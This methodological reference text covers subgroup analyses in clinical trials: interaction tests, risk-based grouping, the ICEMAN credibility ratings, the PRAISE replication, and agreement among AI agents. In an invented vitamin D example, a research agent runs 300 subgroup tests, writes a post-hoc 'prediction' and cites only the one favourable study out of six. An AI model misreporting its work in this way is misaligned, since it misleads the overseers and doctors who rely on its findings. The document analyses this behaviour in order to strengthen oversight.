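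Auditors use various statistical tests with this criterion, but they all detect only whether identity makes any difference. Rahul and colleagues used one that shuffles identities among people, which removes the separate effects of identity along with any interactions. A result stronger than those from the shuffled data may therefore show only that identity matters.

The team's method keeps each identity's separate effect in the comparison data. It predicts each person's ratings by adding up those effects, then randomly flips the sign of whatever the prediction doesn't explain. It sets its threshold by the largest result among all 738 pairs. On continuous ratings that combined several questions, the method gave a false positive in 8.7% of datasets. When the team planted real interactions, the method found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32%, even after the team replaced that criterion's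 faulty check for chance.

The new method differed most from other published methods when the team rounded the ratings to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire. Each of the other methods then reported at least one interaction in 73% or more of the datasets, compared with 20% for the new method. These figures overstate the errors, because rounding can create real interactions. If two identities each raise a rating of 2.0 by 0.3, either one alone gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, but together they give 2.6, which rounds to 3. Rounding made about three of the 738 pairs differ noticeably in an average dataset. On unrounded ratings, one existing method, a regression that allows for unequal variation between groups, had about as few false positives as the new one.

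The same idea could improve the negative control runs for a research agent that looks for subgroups in a drug trial. The analyst would fit a model in which the drug has the same effect on everyone, use it to generate new outcomes, and let the agent search them. Any subgroup difference the agent reports is false, at least on the scale the model uses. Unlike ordinary shuffling, this method preserves the drug's overall benefit.

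### Grouping patients by predicted risk

Some treatments really do work better in certain patients. Rothwell (2005) argues in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials* that subgroup analyses are important when patients differ greatly in their risk of a bad outcome, when a disease may have different underlying mechanisms, or when doctors need to know how soon to treat. For example, streptokinase seems to work better when given earlier. In six trials combined by the ISIS-2 investigators, it reduced the odds of death by 31% in patients treated within three hours and by 14% in those treated after more than six hours (p < 0.02).

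An unexpected subgroup result can also be serious enough to act on. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* describes a trial in which patients with diabetes were nearly twice as likely to die after angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery, as after bypass surgery (p = 0.003). The US National Institutes of Health issued an alert to doctors. That p value comes from comparing the two treatments only among patients with diabetes, so it doesn't show that the difference between the treatments depends on whether a patient has diabetes. But a doctor treating a patient with diabetes could not reasonably ignore the result.

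How cautious to be depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake would be. The ISIS-2 investigators estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it couldn't help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per 1,000, while failing to give aspirin and streptokinase to patients they could help might lead to about 50 deaths per 1,000. With such a large benefit and so little harm, it made sense to treat nearly everyone. The decision is harder when a treatment is toxic or expensive.

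*The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) recommends a way to find important differences without testing one characteristic at a time. Researchers first use a model to predict each patient's risk of the outcome from many characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. The model ideally comes from earlier data, and it does not include which treatment the patient received. They then divide the patients by predicted risk, for instance into quarters, and estimate the treatment's absolute and relative effects in each group. They also run a single test for interaction between treatment and predicted risk.

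Suppose a drug reduces deaths by a quarter at every level of risk but causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. In the lowest-risk group, deaths fall from 2% to 1.5%, so the drug saves one life for every two serious bleeds. In the highest-risk group, deaths fall from 20% to 15%, so it saves five lives for every serious bleed. An interaction test on the relative scale would show no difference between the groups, but many doctors would treat only the high-risk patients.

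This approach replaces dozens of tests with one. If the researchers fix the risk groups in advance, nobody can choose cut points to suit the results. The approach also avoids contradictory advice. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three ordinary subgroups, which might suggest three different effects, but she has only one predicted risk. Combining characteristics also separates high-risk from low-risk patients better than any single characteristic does. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* shows in simulations that this can make the interaction test much more powerful.

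In a companion paper, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) describe a trial of the drug metformin and lifestyle change for preventing diabetes. The absolute benefit of both treatments varied substantially with predicted risk, but the relative effect varied significantly for only one. They also advise caution when a treatment has no overall effect. In a study that included 18 such trials, grouping patients by risk gave no clinically useful result for any of them.

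If researchers build the risk model only from untreated patients, it will fit chance patterns in that group better than in the treated group, and the treatment's effect may seem to change with risk even if it doesn't. Kent and colleagues therefore recommend building the model from both groups when no suitable external model exists.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and used models of this general kind. They judged that 24 of the reports (37%) had found differences that were both credible and large enough to affect treatment. They rated 87% of claims based on predicted risk as credible, compared with 32% of claims from "effect models", which search directly for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. Part of this gap arose because the reviewers' criteria favoured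 analyses with few tests and cut points fixed in advance. Kent was an author of both the review and the PATH statement.

Effect models include most of the machine-learning methods that a research agent might use, and their results can be unstable. In Selby and colleagues' review, two teams applied the same algorithm to data from the same two blood pressure trials, and only one team found that the effect differed between patients. In another study, the results changed with the random seed. A user could ask an agent to repeat such an analysis with 20 seeds, but even if the results agreed, they could still reflect a chance pattern in the data. Nearly all of the most convincing effect models in the review had made accurate predictions in separate groups of patients.

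Risk models can miss differences that have little to do with risk. Seven of the reports used both approaches, and in one of them the effect model added an important finding: steroids helped pneumonia patients with high levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, but not those with low levels. The risk model had not included that measurement. The benefit also does not always rise with risk. In one trial, implanted defibrillators mainly helped heart failure patients at moderate risk, perhaps because the sickest patients were likely to die of something else.

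*A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* extends the PATH approach to health records, where many agents search for effects, by adjusting for known confounders within each risk group. But doctors may have avoided giving a drug to their frailest high-risk patients for reasons the records don't show. The drug would then seem especially effective in high-risk patients, and the interaction test could be highly significant even if the drug worked equally well for everyone.

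## Rating how credible a subgroup claim is

An interaction test assesses whether chance could explain a subgroup difference, but the meaning of its p value depends on facts outside the test, such as whether anyone predicted the difference and how many others the analysts looked at. Methodologists have therefore drawn up criteria for judging a subgroup claim as a whole, the first in the early 1990s. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) reports that 30 groups have since proposed sets of three to 21 criteria.

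Sun, Briel and colleagues used ten criteria in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (2012). These included whether the researchers had tested five or fewer subgroup hypotheses, whether the interaction test was significant, and whether there was a biological rationale. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* traces the list to earlier ones by Yusuf and colleagues and by Oxman and Guyatt, and notes that the list gives no final score.

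These lists could influence treatment. *Evaluating the Credibility of Effect Modification Claims in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Schandelmaier, 2019) describes applying an 11-item checklist in a review of ultrasound for broken bones. Bones healed faster with ultrasound in trials with a high risk of bias, but essentially no faster in trials with a lower risk. The checklist helped convince a guideline panel that this difference was credible, and the panel recommended strongly against the treatment. But Schandelmaier found that some items overlapped, others didn't apply, and the checklist had no instructions for reaching an overall verdict.

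He and his colleagues then built a replacement called ICEMAN, the Instrument for assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. An effect modifier is a characteristic, such as age, that changes how well a treatment works. The team found 36 candidate criteria in 150 publications, and a group of 15 people, including nine outside experts, rated the importance of each. Seventeen potential users, including journal editors and trial researchers, tried out drafts on published claims.

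### The five questions

A rater fills in one form for each combination of outcome, effect measure and modifier. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, the manual, set out five questions for trials, each with four possible answers:

| Question | Definitely reduces credibility | Probably reduces it, or unclear | Probably increases it | Definitely increases it |
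|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | Clearly an afterthought, opposite to the prediction, or biologically very implausible | Vague hypothesis or unclear direction | No earlier protocol, but a clear statement that they predicted it | Earlier protocol with the correct direction |
| 2. Does earlier evidence support the difference? | It points the other way | Little, very indirect or unclear support | Some support, such as a large observational study | Strong support, such as a significant difference in a related trial |
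| 3. What is the interaction p value? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or no test available | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| 4. Did they test few modifiers or allow for the number? | Explicitly exploratory or many tests (for example, more than 10), with no allowance | 4 to 10 with no allowance, or number not given | No protocol, but a clear statement of three or fewer | Protocol with three or fewer, or an analysis that allows for the number |
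| 5. Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Cut point chosen from the results | Cut point of unclear origin | Cut point fixed in advance | Analysis of the full range of values |

The first question is about the direction of the subgroup effect, because a real hypothesis usually has one. In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, the investigators expected vasopressin to have the greater advantage in severely ill patients. The results leaned the other way, which weakens any claim that vasopressin is better for the less severely ill. According to the manual, merely listing age as a possible modifier in a protocol is probably not much better than having no hypothesis.

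For the second question, a rater needs to know about contrary studies as well as supportive ones. In one breast cancer trial, the drug neratinib seemed to work better in women with hormone-sensitive tumours. In their discussion, the researchers mentioned two related trials that showed no difference and three that suggested the opposite. If they had left those trials out, a rater relying on the paper might have answered "unclear" instead of "inconsistent".

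For the third question, the rater uses the p value as reported, even if the analysts ran many tests, because the fourth question covers multiple testing. ICEMAN's p value bands are stricter than those in some other schemes. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* proposes treating an interaction p value between 0.05 and 0.15 as "plausible", whereas ICEMAN labels chance a very likely explanation for any value above 0.05.

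Prespecifying a modifier doesn't answer the fourth question, because the investigators may have prespecified many others. They may also have tried several outcomes, time points or scales.

The fifth question applies only to continuous characteristics. One team studying the cancer drug everolimus reported searching for the cut point on a tumour score that gave the largest difference between subgroups. Even with that cut point, the interaction p value was 0.17.

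A rater can add other considerations, such as whether the effect changes steadily across three or more age groups or whether the same difference appears in related outcomes.

### From five answers to one rating

The rater then marks a point on a line with four areas. They correspond roughly to a less than 25% chance that the difference is real (very low credibility), 25% to 50% (low), 50% to 75% (moderate) and more than 75% (high). The manual suggests these rules:

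- If every answer reduces credibility or is unclear, the rating is very low.
- If two or more answers definitely reduce credibility, the rating is usually low at most.
- If one answer definitely reduces it, or two probably do, the rating is usually moderate at most.
- If no answer reduces it, the rating is very likely high.

The boundary between low and moderate credibility matters most in practice. Doctors should use a separate estimate for each subgroup if the claim rates moderate or higher, and otherwise use the trial's overall result for everyone.

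Schandelmaier's thesis includes a worked example from CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid in injured patients. The drug reduced the risk of death from bleeding by 32% in patients treated within an hour of injury and by 21% in those treated between one and three hours after it, but seemed to increase the risk by 44% in those treated later (interaction p < 0.0001). The investigators said they had predicted that the benefit would shrink with delay, and they had also analysed time as a continuous quantity. But there was no earlier supporting study, and they had planned their four subgroup analyses for different outcomes. The claim's credibility was rated moderate, the highest rating the rules would usually allow in this case.

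The rules are suggestions and leave gaps, such as how to rate a claim with a single answer of "probably reduces". Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that their experts disagreed about them, particularly those for p values. The percentages are also expert judgements. The team hopes to check them against later replications but doubts there will ever be enough.

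### How published claims fare

Sun and colleagues applied their ten criteria to trials published in 2007. Of 207 trials with subgroup analyses, 64 claimed a subgroup effect on the primary outcome. Only six of those claims (9%) had a significant interaction test, and the researchers had correctly specified the direction beforehand for four (6%). Fifty-four claims (84%) met four or fewer criteria. Confident wording was a poor guide to credibility, since only three of the 20 most confidently worded claims met more than five criteria. In *A systematic review reveals that the credibility of subgroup claims*, Hancock, Koes and colleagues also found low credibility among subgroup claims in 38 back pain trials.

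Subgroup claims from cancer trials scored no better on ICEMAN. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 trials published between 2004 and 2020, and rated the credibility of 25 of the 101 subgroup claims as very low, 69 as low, seven as moderate and none as high. Only five claims had an interaction p value of 0.01 or less, and only one of the 379 trials corrected its subgroup analyses for multiple testing.

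*Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how projects that pool patient-level data from several trials plan their subgroup analyses. Of 336 protocols with planned subgroup analyses, 12 (4%) predicted the direction of any subgroup effect. Of the 265 that planned to use continuous characteristics such as age, 15 (6%) planned to keep them continuous. Most subgroup claims from such projects would therefore start with weak answers to the credibility questions about direction and cut points.

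A low rating doesn't show that a claim is false. Sun and colleagues point out that some researchers may have done more than they reported. They also acknowledge that their own criteria lack compelling empirical support. The criteria rest mainly on statistical reasoning and expert agreement.

It is also unclear how closely two raters would agree on a claim's credibility. Sun's reviewers agreed well on whether a paper made a subgroup claim (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but that figure does not cover how credible the claim was. When Schandelmaier and colleagues published ICEMAN, they had not yet tested agreement between raters. In Sherry's study, a single reviewer assessed the differences in effect.

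Judgements can vary within a single review. *Network and pairwise meta-analysis of the effects of novel hypoglycemic agents* rated two unplanned analyses of heart failure patients and described both as including multiple analyses with no correction. It answered the fourth question "definitely no" for one and "probably no" for the other, although it called the latter exploratory, which points to "definitely no" under the manual. Both analyses still received a low overall rating.

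### The vitamin D case

In this invented example, a trial randomly assigns 2,000 patients to a drug or a placebo. Over the next year, 18.9% of the drug group and 21.2% of the placebo group go into hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). A research agent reanalyses the data and reports that the drug works only in people under 60 with low vitamin D:

| Patients | In hospital, drug | In hospital, placebo | Reduction |
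|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 with low vitamin D | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 52 of 200 (26%) | 11.5 points |
| Everyone else | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | None |

The interaction test gives p = 0.01. The agent's paper states that the drug was expected to help people who lack vitamin D but are young enough to have a strong immune response. It cites a large observational study in support. It gives no reason for its cut points and doesn't mention how many subgroups the agent tested.

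A rater first sees only this paper, and later receives the search log:

| Question | With only the paper | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Probably yes. The paper states a prediction. | Definitely no. The agent wrote the prediction after running the test. |
| Earlier evidence | Some support from the observational study | Unclear. The agent found six studies and cited the only one in favour. |
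| Interaction test | Chance may not explain it (p = 0.01) | The same, because the rater uses the p value as reported |
| Number of tests | Unclear | Definitely no. The agent tested 300 subgroups. |
| Cut points | Unclear | Definitely no. The agent tried four ages and three vitamin D levels. |
| Highest usual rating | Moderate | Low |

A rater who saw only the paper could reasonably choose moderate credibility. Doctors would then use a separate estimate for each subgroup and might give the drug only to younger patients with low vitamin D. If the rater also saw the log, doctors would go by the overall result, which doesn't show that the drug works for anyone.

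The number of tests alone would not have changed the rating. If the log had shown the 300 subgroups but no other problem, one answer would have been "definitely no" and one "unclear", and the rules would still have allowed a moderate rating. Yet 300 tests with no real differences will produce, on average, three p values of 0.01 or less. Suppose that three of the 300 differences were real and that the trial had a 30% chance of detecting each at that level. The agent could then expect about one true finding and three false ones, so a typical finding would have a 23% chance of being real, which falls in ICEMAN's very low range.

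ICEMAN's scale for the number of tests effectively stops at about ten, so 11 tests and 5,000 tests get the same answer. This is reasonable for human researchers, since the claims in Sun's survey came from trials that reported a median of six subgroup analyses, but it is much less suitable for an AI agent.

The claim also combines two modifiers, age and vitamin D, but each ICEMAN form takes only one. A rater who treated "under 60 with low vitamin D" as a single yes-or-no characteristic might skip the question about cut points. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the core questions may not be enough for combinations of modifiers or automated subgroup searches. ICEMAN also covers only claims that the effect differs between subgroups. The word "only" in the agent's report adds the claim that the drug does nothing for other patients, but the 95% confidence interval for its effect in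 them runs from about four percentage points of benefit to four of harm.

### Which criteria an AI system weakens

Explanations lose the most value as evidence when an AI agent writes them. Even for human researchers, the manual treats an explanation written after the result as much less credible than one written before, because the investigators probably considered many explanations and kept one that fit. An agent can find a fitting explanation for any result in seconds, as Kucharski's agent did with random noise.

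An explanation is evidence for a finding only if it is easier to produce when the finding is true. If an agent can write a convincing explanation for 95% of real differences and 95% of false ones, a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds that a difference is real. In the vitamin D case, a reader could test this by asking a fresh agent to explain the opposite result, that the drug works only in people over 60 with plenty of vitamin D. The agent might suggest that older people have more to gain and that the drug needs vitamin D to work. If experts who haven't seen the data can't tell which explanation goes with the real result, neither should count as evidence.

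The older criteria are especially vulnerable to this. Sun and colleagues counted a biological rationale as a separate point in a claim's favour, and their wording didn't require researchers to state it in advance. Under ICEMAN, a rationale matters mainly as part of a prediction. But a rater can still answer "probably yes" based on the paper's own statement, and an agent can easily write "we hypothesised" in an introduction after seeing the result.

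The literature search has a similar weakness if the same agent runs it after finding the result. Suppose 40 studies have tested for a difference that doesn't exist. On average, one will find a significant difference in the same direction as the agent's result, which the agent can then cite. The cited study may also be irrelevant. In one of the manual's examples, researchers claimed that the best place to insert a dialysis catheter depended on a patient's weight. The study they cited gave no direct support for such a difference and was published after their trial had begun.

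ICEMAN treats an unstated number of tests like four to ten. For an agent with a loose brief, it could mean thousands.

### Adjusted questions for an AI search

The following questions are this reference's own inference. They are not part of ICEMAN, and nobody has tested them.

| Topic | What an overseer should ask | When to answer "definitely reduces credibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Does a record from before anyone could see the outcomes name this subgroup and direction? How many other predictions does it contain? | The only evidence of a prediction is the agent's report. |
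| Earlier evidence | Did someone who didn't know the result search for studies on both sides? Do those studies compare the subgroups directly? | The search turned up contrary studies that the report left out. |
| Interaction test | Is the p value smaller than the smallest ones the whole procedure produces when no subgroup differs? | Control runs often produce a p value as small. |
| Number of tests | How many subgroups, outcomes and models does the complete log show, including tables the agent only looked at? | There is no complete log, or the analysis doesn't allow for a long search. |
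| Cut points | Does the difference remain at the other cut points in the log, or with the characteristic as a continuous number? | It appears only at the cut point in the report. |

The question about other predictions is needed because an agent can write hundreds of them beforehand, and some will come true by chance.

The overall rule should also cap a finding's rating at low if the finding is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the full search, whatever the other answers are. In the vitamin D case, the Bonferroni correction for 300 tests raises the p value from 0.01 to 1, so this cap alone would keep the rating low.

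These questions would also have protected the rater who had only the paper. Without a dated prediction or a log, two answers would definitely reduce credibility, so the rating could usually be no higher than low. This would sometimes be unfair to a careful analyst who tested one subgroup and kept no records. But software can record an agent's work automatically, so expecting a log is reasonable.

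A strong finding can remain statistically significant even after correction for many tests. The interaction p value for tranexamic acid was below 0.0001, so it would remain below 0.03 after a correction for 300 tests.

### Where the ratings don't fit

Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN for randomised trials and for analyses that combine them. Agents often search health records and surveys instead, where a claim can do well on all five questions and still be false.

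Suppose a useless drug is in ordinary use. Among people under 60, users tend to be healthier, so 10% of them go into hospital in a year, compared with 15% of non-users. Among older people, users and non-users are equally healthy, and 25% of each go into hospital. With 5,000 people in each of the four groups, an interaction test gives a p value of about 0.000004. Suppose also that the researchers predicted this direction in a protocol, tested nothing else and fixed the age limit beforehand, and that a large study of other health records, with the same bias, found the same pattern. No answer to the rating questions would then reduce credibility, so the rules would point to a high rating for a difference that confounding created.

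The manual notes that some methodologists consider interaction tests often robust to confounding of the main effect. This is true when the confounding is about equal in the subgroups. If the drug's users were healthier by the same five percentage points in both age groups, the drug would falsely appear to work, but equally well in each. If the confounding differed between the groups, the drug could falsely appear to work better in one of them.

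The preliminary check on timing can fail too. A rater must confirm that researchers measured the modifier before or at randomisation, but in a survey such as NHANES, researchers may have measured the modifier and the outcome at about the same time. Low vitamin D could then have resulted from poor health rather than preceded it.

For observational data, an overseer should first ask why people in each subgroup received the treatment, and compare the earlier health of treated and untreated people in that subgroup. They can then test, separately in each subgroup, an outcome the treatment can't plausibly affect. If a drug seems to prevent road accidents in people under 60 but not in older people, confounding probably differs between the age groups. The five questions can still help with chance and selective reporting, but the overseer shouldn't use ICEMAN's overall percentages, which are valid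 only if randomisation has dealt with confounding.

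## Replicating a finding on independent data

A subgroup claim can be wrong even if it came from a careful plan, passed an interaction test and received a good credibility rating. The best check is replication, which means looking for the same result in new data. Rerunning the original code on the original data is only reproduction, which should give the same result whether the finding is real or due to chance.

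### Amlodipine and the PRAISE trials

In the 1990s, the PRAISE-1 trial tested the drug amlodipine in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. According to NEJM Clinician, the median follow-up was 14 months, and 63% of the patients had ischaemic disease, in which narrowed arteries have damaged the heart. The rest had heart failure from other causes.

Packer, who led the PRAISE trials, recounts the results with Schiattarella and other colleagues in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* (2026). The investigators had chosen the cause of heart failure in advance as their main subgroup characteristic, and they randomised ischaemic and nonischaemic patients separately. Overall, amlodipine did not significantly reduce deaths and cardiovascular hospital admissions (p = 0.31), and ischaemic patients got no benefit. But among nonischaemic patients it cut the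 risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001), and the interaction test gave p = 0.004. There was also a biological explanation, that these patients might have spasms in the small vessels of the heart, which a drug like amlodipine could relieve. Packer and colleagues now call this an "imagined mechanism".

The claim would have done fairly well on ICEMAN, the credibility instrument. Its interaction p value was below 0.005, it needed no cut point, and it concerned the main subgroup in the plan. Even if a rater marked it down for lacking a clear predicted direction and strong earlier evidence, ICEMAN's rules would still usually allow a moderate rating, and doctors would then have given amlodipine to nonischaemic patients.

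The investigators instead ran a second trial, PRAISE-2, which used the same protocol and dose but enrolled only nonischaemic patients. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013), the full report, covers 1,654 patients over a median of 33 months. In the amlodipine group 278 patients died, compared with 262 in the placebo group, for a hazard ratio of 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.29). The trial was large enough for that interval to rule out any reduction in the risk of death greater than 8%.

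The report also combines the nonischaemic patients from both trials, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.97. The figure from PRAISE-2 alone is the fairer test, because the PRAISE-1 result prompted the question and including it biases the combined estimate towards a benefit.

Packer presented the PRAISE-2 results at a cardiology meeting in 2000 and said that the earlier benefit was most likely due to chance, according to *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000*. The full report did not appear until 2013, so until then a journal search would have found a full account of the promising trial but not of the one that contradicted it. A research agent that searches published articles for earlier evidence can easily miss a failed replication for the same reason.

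A p value of 0.004 can be this misleading if real subgroup differences are rare. Suppose investigators run 1,000 planned interaction tests and 50 of the differences are real. A trial with 80% power to detect its main effect has only about an 8% chance of detecting, at the 0.005 level, an equally large difference in effect between two halves of its patients. The investigators can expect four true findings and almost five false ones. The figure of 50 is a guess, but the example shows how a claim can pass every earlier check and still be about as likely to be false as true.

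In a review, Packer and colleagues list other planned subgroup findings in heart failure that later trials did not confirm. In a trial of perindopril, patients with an earlier heart attack had a 62% lower risk on the drug, while others had little benefit (interaction p = 0.034). In a trial of praliciguat, the drug seemed to help younger patients (p = 0.004) and women (p = 0.04). These cases are weaker evidence than PRAISE because the later trials often tested a related drug. Packer and colleagues also argue against dividing heart failure patients into types, so their examples may not be typical.

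They would place modest confidence in a subgroup finding only if the treatment worked in the trial as a whole and later trials consistently showed the same difference. The treatment did not work in PRAISE-1 as a whole, so the subgroup finding had failed the first condition before anyone tried to replicate it.

### How often anyone tries

Most subgroup claims are never tested in a follow-up trial like PRAISE-2. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 117 claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 of the claims (39%) had a statistically significant interaction test. Of those 46, investigators had prespecified 13 and adjusted one for multiple testing.

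Other researchers had tried to corroborate five of the 46, either in a new trial or by combining trials. None of the five attempts found a significant difference.

All five attempts at corroboration failed, which is discouraging, but five is a small sample. If 45% of such claims could be corroborated, there would be a 5% chance of five failures in a row. Some of the attempts may also have missed a real difference, since interaction tests have low power. The stronger result is that 41 of the 46 claims had no follow-up, so nobody knows whether those claims could be corroborated.

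### One trial or two

Drug regulators used to require replication routinely. BioPharma Dive dates the US standard of two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an approval) to the 1960s. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, its chance of doing so in both of two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600.

A very small p value from one trial does not replace a second trial, even if it looks just as strong. For deaths among nonischaemic patients in PRAISE-1, p was below 0.001, which means that a useless drug would show so large a benefit less than once in 2,000 trials. By p value alone, that is stronger evidence than two ordinary trials. But it was not the trial's main result, and it attracted attention because it was striking. A second trial also protects against faults in the first one, which a small p value cannot do.

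The FDA's default requirement for drug approval is one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced this policy in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* when both held senior posts at the agency, and news outlets reported the one-trial default in February 2026. The confirmatory evidence can come from research on the drug's mechanism, animal studies, related drugs or diseases, routine medical care, or a second trial. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that the law has not changed, because Congress allowed this route in 1997. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column from 3 December, still treats the policy as current.

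Practice had shifted years earlier. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that since 2017 new drugs have most often been approved on a single study, which Kaplan considers a reason for concern about the strength of the evidence. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial reduces false positives in theory, but argue that companies can now design one trial well enough. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

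The new default gives little support for acting on a research agent's finding, because it applies to well-controlled trials and an agent usually searches data collected for another purpose. Counting mechanisms as confirmation is also riskier when an agent proposes them. A laboratory test showing that amlodipine relieves spasms in nonischaemic patients would have been real evidence, but the suggestion that it might do so was only an explanation that fitted the result.

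### Testing KOSMOS's best finding

*When AI Does Science* tests three hypotheses from KOSMOS, an AI scientist released in November 2025, against thousands of random genes or gene sets. The table has four rows because one hypothesis involves two genes.

| KOSMOS's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or sets that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA damage response genes react more strongly to radiation through p53, a protective gene | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
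| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing | 1.7% on concordance, 37% on size of effect | Uncertain |

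Calling the p53 claim false is too strong. With four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would have a p value of 0.083, so these data give no reason to believe the claim, but they could not refute it either.

A bigger problem with the verdict of "supported" is that the comparison with random genes makes no allowance for any search. CDO1 did better than 99.6% of random genes, which would be impressive if KOSMOS had named the gene before seeing the data. But humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a system that searched them all for strong correlations would find about 78 (0.39%) that did at least as well as CDO1. KOSMOS may have considered far fewer than 20,000, because it also drew on published research.

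Chance could easily produce a similar number. If no gene had a real link with the response, about 0.25% of genes tested on 16 cell lines, or about 50 out of 20,000, would still show a correlation of 0.70 or more in either direction. A correlation would have to be about 0.90 to survive a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 tests.

The audit also used the same 16 cell lines in which KOSMOS had found the pattern, as its authors acknowledge. If the correlation arose by chance in those lines, rechecking it in the same lines could not reveal that.

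A proper test would fix the gene, the direction and the list of responding genes before measuring new cell lines. It should also include enough cell lines to detect a weaker correlation than the first estimate, which may be inflated. If the true correlation is 0.4, a study needs about 47 cell lines to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and another study of 16 would miss it about two times in three. Until someone does such a test, CDO1 is a reasonable idea for an experiment.

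### Why agreement among agents is not replication

Running 150 agents on the same data is much cheaper than collecting new data, but all the agents inherit whatever chance patterns the data contain. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, though it can look like it. If 150 agents had run the same education test on Kucharski's 100 simulated people, all of them would have found the same false positive, with p = 0.019.

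A simple formula shows the limit. Suppose the errors from the data and from each agent's choices are independent, and someone averages the agents' estimates:

typical error = √(data error² + analysis error² ÷ number of agents)

If the data error is 3 and the analysis error is 2, one agent has a typical error of 3.6. Averaging 150 agents reduces it to 3.0, and only more data can reduce it further.

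In practice, the agents' choices are not independent either. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents see each other's work. Their 150 Claude agents answered six questions about trading in a stock fund, then revised their work after AI reviewers criticised each report. Many changed their methods, but the spread of their estimates barely changed.

Next, every agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. For some measures, the spread in results among the agents using them then fell by 80% to 99%. On the question of how much trades move prices, four of the five reports used the same measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. Someone who saw only the final reports would have taken this for a consensus.

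The agents were largely copying the model reports, which differed on whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The model reports widened the overall spread of estimates on two of the six questions. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were more alike within the dominant methods but no more correct than the first ones.

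A November study suggests that agents that have talked to each other should not be counted as independent replicates. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of a model discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies filled in an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after the discussions. Their answers changed by about 0.18 points more per trait, on the questionnaire's rating scale, than those of copies that had read the same briefing but held no discussion.

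Copies from the same discussion could also resemble one another, which would reduce the information they provide. If the correlation between n agents is ρ, treating them as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the most extreme of four cases, ρ was 0.129, so the eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. At the same correlation, 150 agents would provide about as much as seven independent ones.

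These figures come from a personality questionnaire, so they may not carry over to research tasks. The correlation was slightly negative in at least one of the four cases. Copies that wrote at similar length on their own also changed, and the difference from the copies that talked was not statistically significant, so long sessions may cause much of the change. Zheng and colleagues' advice to count each interacting group as one observation is still sensible. Even fully independent agents would share the same dataset.

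Agreement between agents that worked separately provides some information. If they chose different methods, it shows that the result doesn't depend on one choice. All of the agents should finish before any of them sees another's report.

### Experiments that could refute the claim

Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis can't solve this problem. They think agents do well at programming because a program is soon tested and either passes or fails. An agent analysing data has no such test, so it can keep changing the model or the exclusions, and each change adds another plausible explanation of the same data. Because only new measurements can rule explanations out, Fa and Culjak would treat agents' results in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

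For work that involves no experiment, they also propose that each claim come with the best attempt to refute it, and that journals require code and data that reviewers' own agents can use to try to refute the claim. Scientists used to skip such checks because they took time, which is a much weaker excuse now that agents can do them.

They want experiments in which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a survey links low vitamin D to depression. Vitamin D may protect people from depression, or time outdoors may both raise vitamin D and improve mood. A second survey should find the same link under either explanation, so it can't distinguish them. A trial that randomly assigns people to vitamin D or a placebo can, because only the first explanation predicts a difference in mood between the two groups.

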